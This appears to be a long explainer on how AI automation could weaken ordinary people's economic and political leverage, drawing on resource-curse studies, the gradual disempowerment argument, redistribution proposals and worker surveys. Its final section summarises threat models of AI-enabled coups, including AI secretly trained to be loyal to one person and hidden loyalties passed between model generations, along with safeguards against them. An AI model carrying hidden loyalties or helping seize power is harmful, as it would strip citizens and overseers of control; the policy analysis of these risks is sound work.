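1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, by voting or revolting.
2. A government that lives on taxes earns more when its people earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and courts. Companies that need skilled staff offer high salaries, and some technology firms even do their employees' laundry.
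3. Once AI does the work more cheaply, companies have no reason to hire people, and governments can live on taxes from AI companies. Educating a child no longer brings in any money.
4. Governments and companies therefore stop spending on people, who can't support themselves by working.
5. People without money find it hard to make demands, so they end up depending on charity.

Customers who insist on human workers may not help much. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine point out that somebody still has to pay for the school.

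The fourth step does not necessarily follow, because voters may insist on supporting people who bring in no revenue, as they do with pensioners. The argument therefore depends on whether people would keep their political power once their work had lost its value. Oil states offer some evidence, because many have had large incomes without needing most of their citizens' work.

### Oil and democracy

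Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that exported more fuel, relative to the size of their economy, were less democratic five years later. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and accounted for each country's income, earlier democracy score, Muslim share of the population, and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He estimates that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

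Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea of the rentier state, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

Oil did less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country with 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He found no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

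But oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any. One way to address this is to compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did so, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant, as he mentions in a footnote.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) makes this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. It finds that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, and that in many of its tests they became slightly more democratic.

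In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data and raised two objections. First, many countries became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil country that did too may still have ended up less democratic than it would have been without oil. Second, most of the data comes from a time when governments had little oil money. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the late 1960s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

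The gap between countries with and without oil opened up soon afterwards:

| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Less than $100 of oil per person | At least $100 | At least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Over the 22 years of the later period, these yearly chances add up to about 56% for countries with little or no oil, 29% for oil producers and 15% for major producers.

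Andersen and Ross also find the change when they compare each country with itself over time, but the effect is modest. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on which year they treat as the turning point. They admit they can't prove that governments' control of the profits caused the change. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

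Oil money has probably helped dictators survive since the 1970s, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Andersen and Ross cite several studies that found oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. If AI income works the same way, it is more likely to entrench existing dictatorships than to end democracies.

### Taxes and what people demand

One explanation for oil's effect is that a government with oil money can avoid taxing its people, and people who don't pay taxes demand less of it. Ross found that countries were more democratic when taxes on goods, incomes and profits made up a larger share of government revenue. Taking these taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so they may explain part of it. But he counted taxes on companies together with taxes on people, so his result can't show what would happen if a government stopped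 taxing workers and taxed AI companies instead.

A randomised experiment gives more direct evidence. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, collected property tax from ordinary residents for the first time. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied the campaign. Tax collectors visited a randomly chosen set of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, where they went from door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Elsewhere, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but hardly anyone did.

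The tax collectors' visits raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. They also raised the share of residents who went to a public meeting with officials or handed in an assessment of the government, from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost a typical participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

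People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who didn't. But people on the tax register were more likely to take part, which suggests that they were bargaining over whether to pay. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," said one resident, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because some people took part after they had already paid.

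The experiment measured what people demanded but not whether they got it. ICTD, a tax research centre, adds that many residents had never been asked for this tax before, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts once people are used to paying. It also doesn't show that people who have voted for generations would lose interest in politics if their taxes fell to zero.

Kananga's residents also had an unusually strong bargaining position, since nearly nine in ten didn't pay the tax. Employees in rich countries can't easily refuse, because their employers deduct income tax before paying them. Their leverage over the government probably comes more from votes and strikes. Because the Kananga campaign taxed property, it suggests that people can bargain over taxes without a job, as long as they have something worth taxing.

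### How automation changes the tax base

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies come to supply a similar share of government revenue in other countries, the curse may be beginning there.

Automation could change where governments get their revenue without making them poorer. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 40% and income from capital at 20%.

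| | Output | Labour share | Tax revenue | Revenue as share of output | Part of revenue paid by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 32 | 32% | 75% |
| Some automation | 112 | 55% | 35 | 31% | 71% |
| Much more | 300 | 20% | 72 | 24% | 33% |
| Full automation | 1,000 | 0% | 200 | 20% | 0% |

In the last row, the government has six times as much money, but none of it comes from workers. It could easily afford to support them, but it would depend entirely on the owners of the machines for revenue.

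*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the early part of this shift for the 27 European Union countries. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12%. If governments expand public services as much as people want, the budget deficit increases by nearly 1% of output, mostly because capital is taxed less than labour.

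If governments instead keep public services at today's level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% people would want but still an increase. The model leaves out unemployment, though, and covers only a small step towards full automation.

The outlook is worse for countries where foreigners own the machines, because the profits go abroad. Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit can then grow even if public services don't. AI companies may also be hard to tax at home. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational companies can assign software and other intangible property to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. The paper favors taxing AI use in the customer's country instead.

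Higher taxes on the remaining workers couldn't fill the gap. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of output:

s ÷ (1 + e × s)

Here s is the labour share and e measures how much people's taxable earnings shrink as taxes rise. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% of output when the labour share is 10%.

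Countries without AI companies might resemble the oil exporters of the 1950s, whose oil profits went mostly to foreign firms. Their rulers would not have large AI revenues to spend on police or on buying support. But these countries would also lose the taxes on wages that pay for schools and pensions.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It found oil in 1969 and has saved so much of the income that its national fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil.

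Norway shows that an elected government can receive enormous income from natural resources and still serve its people. But it doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing workers, because about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of that depends on Norwegians having jobs.

The Gulf monarchies depend much less on their citizens' work than most governments do, and most of them treat their citizens well. But oil money alone doesn't guarantee good treatment. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

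The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman faced a rebellion in the south when he came to power in 1970. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. It also sent troops into Bahrain to support the monarchy against protesters.

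Gulf citizens have welfare but little control over their governments. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could block some of the government's plans, but the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. His government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. People who live well at a ruler's discretion can lose what they have and be unable to reverse the decision.

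The Gulf also complicates the dependence argument. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The state needs their work far more than its own citizens' work, yet, like the serfs of eastern Europe, they gain little from being needed. They have fewer rights than citizens and get much less from the state, which has little to fear from a strike because it can deport the strikers.

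So people whose work nobody needs can live very well, at least if their rulers still fear them or feel obliged to them. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear would protect people once a government had advanced AI, because the government could detect most plots early and put down revolts with drones. If they are right, Oman is a poor model for an automated dictatorship, even though its welfare state has lasted for decades.

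### How AI differs from oil

Oil stays valuable in the ground, but an AI model can be out of date within a year. Its owner has to keep paying for new chips, power stations and research, which leaves a ruler less to spend on police or on rewarding supporters. In that respect, AI is less of a curse than oil. But the need to keep spending also makes things worse, because a government afraid of falling behind would have a reason to spend all its spare money on computers instead of people.

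Competition would also reduce the profits. If several companies sell similar AI, they have to cut their prices, so much of the gain goes to their customers and less easy money is left for any government or company to capture. But the dependence argument doesn't require AI to be very profitable. Cheap AI replaces workers at least as well as expensive AI, so competition could prevent a rentier state and still leave governments with little reason to educate anyone.

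Oil states sell to countries where people still work and earn money. If every country automated, AI companies would lose money by paying taxes to fund welfare so that people could keep buying their products. Suppose a company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to people, and they spend it all on products that cost the company $40 to make. The company is $40 worse off than if it had paid nothing and sold nothing. Drago and Laine expect AI's owners to trade land, energy, computers and robots with one another instead.

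Other countries' need for workers also protects people in oil states. Millions of Venezuelans left when their economy collapsed, and many found jobs abroad. The option to leave would be worth much less if no country needed workers.

Oil runs out, or customers may stop wanting it. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries partly for this reason, which gives its government some reason to care about its people's skills. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out, so a government that got its revenue from AI would have less reason to prepare for needing people again.

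Finally, oil income can pay for workers and soldiers but can't replace them. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on his armed forces. In late 1978, striking oil workers stopped Iran's oil exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell. His government had still needed a few tens of thousands of people to produce the oil, and soldiers willing to defend it. If machines had done both jobs, the Shah might have stayed in power.

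## Could votes, ownership and law keep people in control once their work is not needed?

People whose work nobody needed would still have votes and legal rights, and some would own shares or land. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this would be enough. They set out the case for gradual disempowerment in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
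2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without their work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
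5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

The paper uses coffee as its example of implicit influence. Nobody voted for a supply of coffee, but farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. A strike combines the two kinds of influence, since it is a deliberate act that works only because the employer needs the strikers. Automation would directly weaken strikes but not votes, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

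Very little of the argument rests on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues give two main figures, both for the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and workers' pay has made up about 60% for over a century. (They call the workers' share remarkably stable, though it fell in the 2000s.) These figures show that the economy depends on people's work and spending, but not that institutions treat people well for that reason. The evidence on that from oil states and the history of voting rights is mixed. The third claim is a prediction. The paper supports the fourth and fifth mostly with examples, such as the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising, and infers the sixth from the rest.

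Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. One early figure of this kind comes from the software company where about nine times as many changes now go through without human review as before.

### Richer but less important

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

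Differences in saving would be enough to cause the relative kind. Suppose people own half of all capital and AI systems own the other half. Capital earns 10% a year. People spend half their earnings and reinvest the rest, while AI systems reinvest everything.

| Years later | People's wealth, compared with the start | People's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | 4.3 times | 20% |
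| 60 | 19 times | 6% |
| 100 | 132 times | 1% |

AI systems can't legally own property today, so this would require changing the law or getting around it. But the same arithmetic applies when ordinary households are compared with a few very rich people who reinvest nearly all their income.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar economy, in which people and autonomous AI both accumulate capital and people's share of it gradually shrinks to almost nothing. Inequality among people could fall at the same time. A government that tracked only wages, average wealth and inequality might not notice that people were losing their share.

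Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. They also worry that AI systems could keep spreading a harmful ideology even if it ruined its human followers, whereas a movement that does this now usually dies out with them.

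### Losses that feed on one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state, can move the problem somewhere else. If people lose their jobs to machines and live on government support instead, they lose economic influence over the state, which gains influence over them by providing their income. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

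The same connections can work in people's favour. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes AI companies, and campaigners can shame a company into changing its behaviour. The paper accepts that the connections are neutral, but argues that incentives would make the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones.

How much influence people lose in total depends on the strength of the feedback, meaning how much further loss each loss causes. If each loss causes another g times as large somewhere else, and g is below 1, an initial loss of 10 points leads to a total loss of 10 ÷ (1 − g) points. That is about 14 points if g is 0.3 and 100 points if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the losses never stop. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be effectively irreversible. This requires strong feedback, but they don't estimate how strong the feedback is.

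### Votes

Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. Between 2016 and 2020, Britain froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension by at least 2.5% a year, even though employers had far more use for people of working age than for pensioners. In 2024, the government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners, but after a public outcry it gave the payment back to most of them in 2025. The dependence argument does not predict the pension increases or the return of the heating payment, but pensioners' numbers and high turnout at elections explain both fairly well.

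After full automation, even more people would live on public money. They would probably be a large majority of voters, which should help them.

But pensioners live in states that still need workers, and their working children could strike if a government cancelled elections. Many voters also think it is fair to support pensioners, because most pensioners worked and paid taxes for decades and because younger voters expect to be old one day. People who had never worked could not point to decades of work and taxes, although voters might not care if hardly any of them worked either.

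Votes are also weak when a government depends on someone outside the electorate. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms their country's creditors had offered. Eight days later their government accepted similarly harsh terms, including pension cuts, because the banks were running out of money and the vote, though free and honestly counted, had not given it a good alternative. A country that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and could not run its hospitals without them, might be in a similar position if the companies threatened to leave.

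Unequal access to AI could weaken the case for giving everyone one vote. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that this rule assumes citizens have roughly equal powers of judgement, and that AI strains the assumption. This seems to me a lesser threat, since voters have always differed widely in education and democracies have mostly stopped weighting votes by it. It would be more serious if voters could no longer tell what their representatives had done. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but voters would be choosing between people who made few of the decisions.

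### Ownership

Someone who owns enough capital doesn't need a job, but most people own very little of it. Growiec and colleagues take figures on inequality from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. The figures are Gini coefficients, which range from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

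Wages limit the effect of unequal wealth today, because everyone has only one brain, however much they inherit. If machines did all the work, income would be distributed like capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this by assuming that each household receives AI labour according to its wealth when AI arrives. In the simplest version, a household 10% richer gets 10% more. This rule is not a finding, and the same formula can give poorer households the larger share. But the model illustrates why the distribution of wealth just before full automation could matter for a very long time.

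Trammell and Patel think taxing capital may be the only way to limit inequality once automation is widespread. They expect this to need international cooperation, because owners can move capital abroad. Land can't be moved, but they point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so it would be a long time before taxing them raised enough.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) instead favour taxes on consumption during the transition, because these discourage investment less than taxes on capital do. They would also give people shares in AI companies early on, which could avoid the need for heavy taxes on capital later. But consumption taxes stop working well if AI uses most of what the economy produces for something other than human consumption, such as building more AI. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments would then have to tax capital directly.

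Another objection, which Kulveit and colleagues cite from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats owned most of what was valuable when the Industrial Revolution began. They stayed rich for generations but lost power relative to entrepreneurs who owned factories. A family with a house and a pension fund might likewise do well out of AI without having any say over it.

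Owners also rely on someone to enforce their property rights. Governments seized foreign oil companies' assets in the 1970s, and they could seize data centres too. That would help people without property if they controlled the government, but it would hurt small savers who had no control over it. Owners have a reason to weaken votes that could take some of their income, so ownership can undermine the protection that votes give.

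### Law

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more confident about politics. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), they propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every action in its name would need a digital certificate, so a court could trace it to a human owner.

They consider the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. They answer that automation will make somebody rich anyway, quite possibly a few AI developers, and that governments can tax registered companies. Taxes might even do less economic damage than they do now, because an AI may not respond to a tax by choosing more leisure. For other kinds of disempowerment, they rely on voters, since "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives,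 and regulate AI". Voters could ban AI from critical industries, let a company grow only if it has proved trustworthy, or require developers to train their systems in different ways so that the systems don't all share the same goals.

These are sensible powers, and the registry would make them easier to use. But the proposal assumes that people will keep the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. They predict that companies will have more money to spend on politics, governments will have less to fear from ignoring voters, and laws will become too complicated for people to follow, not that anyone will abolish elections. A legal right to regulate AI would survive these changes, just as Black citizens in Louisiana kept their constitutional right to vote while fewer and fewer of them could register.

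Arbel and colleagues also mention in a footnote that owners might find it worthwhile to reward their AI managers by letting them use some of the company's assets for the AIs' own goals. That could give the managers a reason to behave well, but it could also let AI systems start to build up capital of their own.

### Replacing the lost leverage

Several proposals would give people a new source of income. Fewer would give them something to withhold.

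Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in one model. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work, and its effect on inequality depends largely on who pays for it. No country has permanently adopted one. Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. Those payments grow with the economy, whereas a legislature has to keep raising a basic income, and owners of capital would lobby against increases.

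They find that a token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, raises the least money in the long run. In their model, software is easy to copy onto any available computer, so it becomes plentiful and earns very little, while chips and robots stay scarce and earn nearly everything. A 20% tax on AI services would raise 6% of all income if those services received 30% of it, but only 0.4% if they received 2%. This result depends on competition. If a few companies kept the best models to themselves, they could keep charging high prices, and a token tax would still raise a lot.

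*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, proposes that countries cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find it harder to evade payment because they would have to pay before they built anything.

Each of these could end if somebody with enough power wanted it to.

| Proposal | What people would get | Who could take it away |
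|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment | The legislature, in any year's budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | The government that controls the fund |
| Basic capital | A personal share of capital income | The legislature, or companies that move abroad |
| Token tax | Payments out of the revenue | The legislature, or companies that shift their profits |
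| Permits for robots and compute | Payments out of permit sales | Any large country that breaks the agreement |
| Keys to compute | A right to use, lease or withhold computing | Whoever makes the chips and controls the locks |

Alaska shows how people can lose part of a public payment even when they can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, cutting each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. The governor's successor won the next election after promising full dividends, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would provide. Voters' anger had some effect, but it didn't fully reverse the cut.

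People can also give up a stake voluntarily. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold theirs cheaply, which helped a few buyers gain control of large companies. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to sell their basic capital. They also mention a scheme meant to discourage companies from leaving the country by basing each company's contribution on its sales there, wherever it has its headquarters.

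*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute. That portion would run only if the citizen activated it or leased the key to someone else. People could then withhold compute as workers now withhold labour, so this proposal comes closest to replacing the strike.

If citizens held keys to 30% of all compute, and output were proportional to the compute in use, refusing to unlock any of their share would cut output by 30%. That is far more than a general strike would cut it in Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. So the keys could give people real leverage, but only if they also covered new computers. If total compute doubled every year and the new chips had no locks, the keys would cover less than 1% of it after five years.

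Leasing could also weaken people's control. Withholding a single key would achieve nothing because it would be a tiny fraction of the total, so most people would probably lease theirs for the income. A long lease would give up control, just as selling a voucher did in Russia. If the leases were short and all ended on the same day, people could still strike. Unions time their contracts to expire together for the same reason.

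Giving people AI itself is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the files. But *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that published models are not enough, because few people have the compute to train new ones, and a citizen with an old model would fall behind. It also considers publicly owned compute, such as Europe's AI Factories. These could give people access to AI, though the government that funds them could close them.

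### Why would anyone with an obedient adviser let this happen?

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that people would stand by while they lost control. If AI does what its users want, an owner can ask it whether her company is drifting away from her aims, and a voter can ask whether a new law would reduce his power. Both would get a warning in time to act.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may see the problem and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't. Suppose two rival companies each have people check their AI's important decisions. Each company's position is worth 10 to its owners, including the value they place on staying in control. If one company drops the checks, it works faster and takes customers from the other, so its position is worth 13 and its rival's 4. If both drop them, neither gains customers and each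 position is worth 8. An honest adviser would tell each company's owners to drop the checks, because they would have 13 rather than 10 if the rival kept its checks, and 8 rather than 4 if it didn't. If both follow that advice, each ends up with a position worth 8 instead of 10.

A fine of 5 for dropping the checks would solve this, and both owners should vote for it. But governments compete too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country which limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't, so the countries with the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least power. They also expect companies to try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and see limits on AI's influence mostly as temporary measures.

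This reply is partly right, but it doesn't show that everybody would lose control. Competition may force an owner to stop checking individual decisions without forcing her to give up the power to sell the company, replace its AI or close it. If the AI is obedient, those powers still work. It is more likely that a small number of owners and officials would keep control and most other people would lose it. The owners would lose control too only if competition made using those powers ruinous, or if the systems became so complicated that owners no longer knew what to ask for.

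Obedient AI advisers could also make agreements easier by finding terms that both sides accept and checking that both keep to them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, as well as tools for collective bargaining. Voters would need to know that their delegates were working for them and not for the companies that trained them. Good advice also can't give leverage to people who have none, such as Greek voters in 2015, who had advisers.

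### What exposed workers want now

People still have most of their leverage, so it matters whether those who expect to lose their jobs are using it. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they mainly value in their jobs: pay, the work itself, the company of others, or status.

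Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were, if anything, less worried about its effect on politics than other workers. They were not significantly more likely to say they would vote for a populist or right-wing party in any of the four groups. This may be because many of them were optimistic about other people's prospects. Of the workers who expected AI to replace them and cared most about something other than pay, about half thought it would make work more available in their industry.

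Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about its political effects. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. So the political reaction may depend on people seeing job losses as a shared problem, as a strike or a new party would too. A single survey can't establish this, because people who already distrust politics may expect the worst from AI.

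Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. Most would have left for their current salary or less, but a fifth would have refused even 120% of it. For that fifth, money alone would not make up for losing their jobs, even if nobody could ever revoke the payments.

Workers who felt more threatened by AI asked for less. A typical difference in how likely they thought AI was to replace them went with a drop of about two percentage points of salary among those motivated mainly by pay, and about four among those who most valued the company of others. Jacobs can't tell whether the threat itself lowered their demands, but we would expect this from the worked bargain, since a worker who expects to lose her job soon gives up less by accepting a poor offer. If that is the explanation, people who wait until they feel threatened to negotiate a basic income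 will probably settle for a smaller one.

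## How would AI change power between rulers and soldiers, and between countries?

A vote or a share certificate is worth something only while the people with weapons respect it. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within three hours 190 members got inside and voted the decree down.

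Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. It concerns future systems that would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

### Coups without soldiers

The simplest way to stage such a coup is with machines that openly obey the head of state. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which comes first. The head of an AI company could also order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would do the same for the one after it, until machines loyal to him controlled the army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to hack the army's machines, or to build drones in factories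 with no workers who might expose the plan.

A plotter wouldn't need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the way.

Replacing officers with copies of one AI system would make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each of whom is 90% likely to obey, and they decide independently. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of an AI system that is also 90% likely to obey replace them, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all obey is close to 90%. Real officers don't decide independently, because each tries to guess what the others will do, but they are much less alike than copies of a program.

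Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent AI developers, one of its main safeguards, and the same arithmetic explains why. If a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting any one developer's system and needs to corrupt three, the chance of success is 0.1%. If all three suppliers used the same AI to design their robots, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Forethought also wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to let outside auditors search it for hidden loyalties. It says no single person should command enough machines for a coup, so large operations would need approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto them. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and fitting the weapons with off-switches that people control.

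A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But Forethought argues that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity, and that other powerful people would oppose the removal of rules that also protect them.

### How often have soldiers refused?

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, looked at 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that a dictator go and the police could not contain them. The dictator then needed the army. These totals come from their list of cases:

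| The army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused, or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with data |

In just over half of the cases, the army did not defend the ruler. The table probably overstates how much the army's refusal mattered, because generals are more likely to abandon a ruler who is about to fall anyway. But it misses some refusals, since it records only the army's first response. For example, Iran in 1978 counts as a case of force, although the army later declared itself neutral.

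Even the 12 rulers who fell after their armies used force mostly fell because they lost other supporters. In Poland in 1970, the party leader's colleagues pushed him out after soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising. In Thailand, the king intervened in 1973 and 1992. A dictator with robot soldiers would still depend on allies like these, unless AI could do their jobs too.

Researchers disagree about whether peaceful protest makes soldiers more likely to refuse orders. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, found that peaceful campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They thought one reason was that soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed people. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that Chenoweth and Stephan's later book misreported some results and that its main finding is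 not robust. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence on soldiers' refusals "limited and mixed". This dispute over which kind of protest works better casts little doubt on the importance of what the army does.

Soldiers have also defeated coups by refusing orders. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and roughly as many failed. In 1961, French conscripts in Algeria ignored the generals who had seized Algiers. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

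But soldiers who can disobey a dictator can also overthrow an elected government. Of the six coups in the table, four replaced one dictator with another. Machines that reliably obeyed a lawful government would end ordinary military coups, which would benefit countries that have had many. Established democracies hardly ever have coups, so they would gain much less from obedient machines and would still risk a leader misusing them.

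Rulers have also become better at surviving protests, even without robots. Since 2010, governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy, according to the *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard's Ash Center. Of the eight armies in the table that have faced protests since 2011, only Tunisia's sided with the protesters without staging a coup.

### Slow armies, rival forces and machines that refuse

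Armies may adopt autonomous weapons slowly, because they have good reason to be careful with machines that could turn on them and because no robot today can replace an infantryman. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome this caution, especially in wartime.

However, a government could stop depending on many of its officials long before it had robot soldiers. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which language models already do well. A government that used language models for this work would still need people to make arrests.

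Many rulers also protect themselves from coups by keeping a presidential guard or an armed police force separate from the army, so that plotters have to win over or defeat several organisations. But dividing the security forces makes them less likely to side with the public. In research that Peace Science Digest summarises, the likelihood that security forces defect during an uprising falls from 76% to 14% when a country divides them moderately instead of minimally. Buying military AI from several companies might have a similar drawback, because it would stop any one company from taking over but not a president who controlled all the machines.

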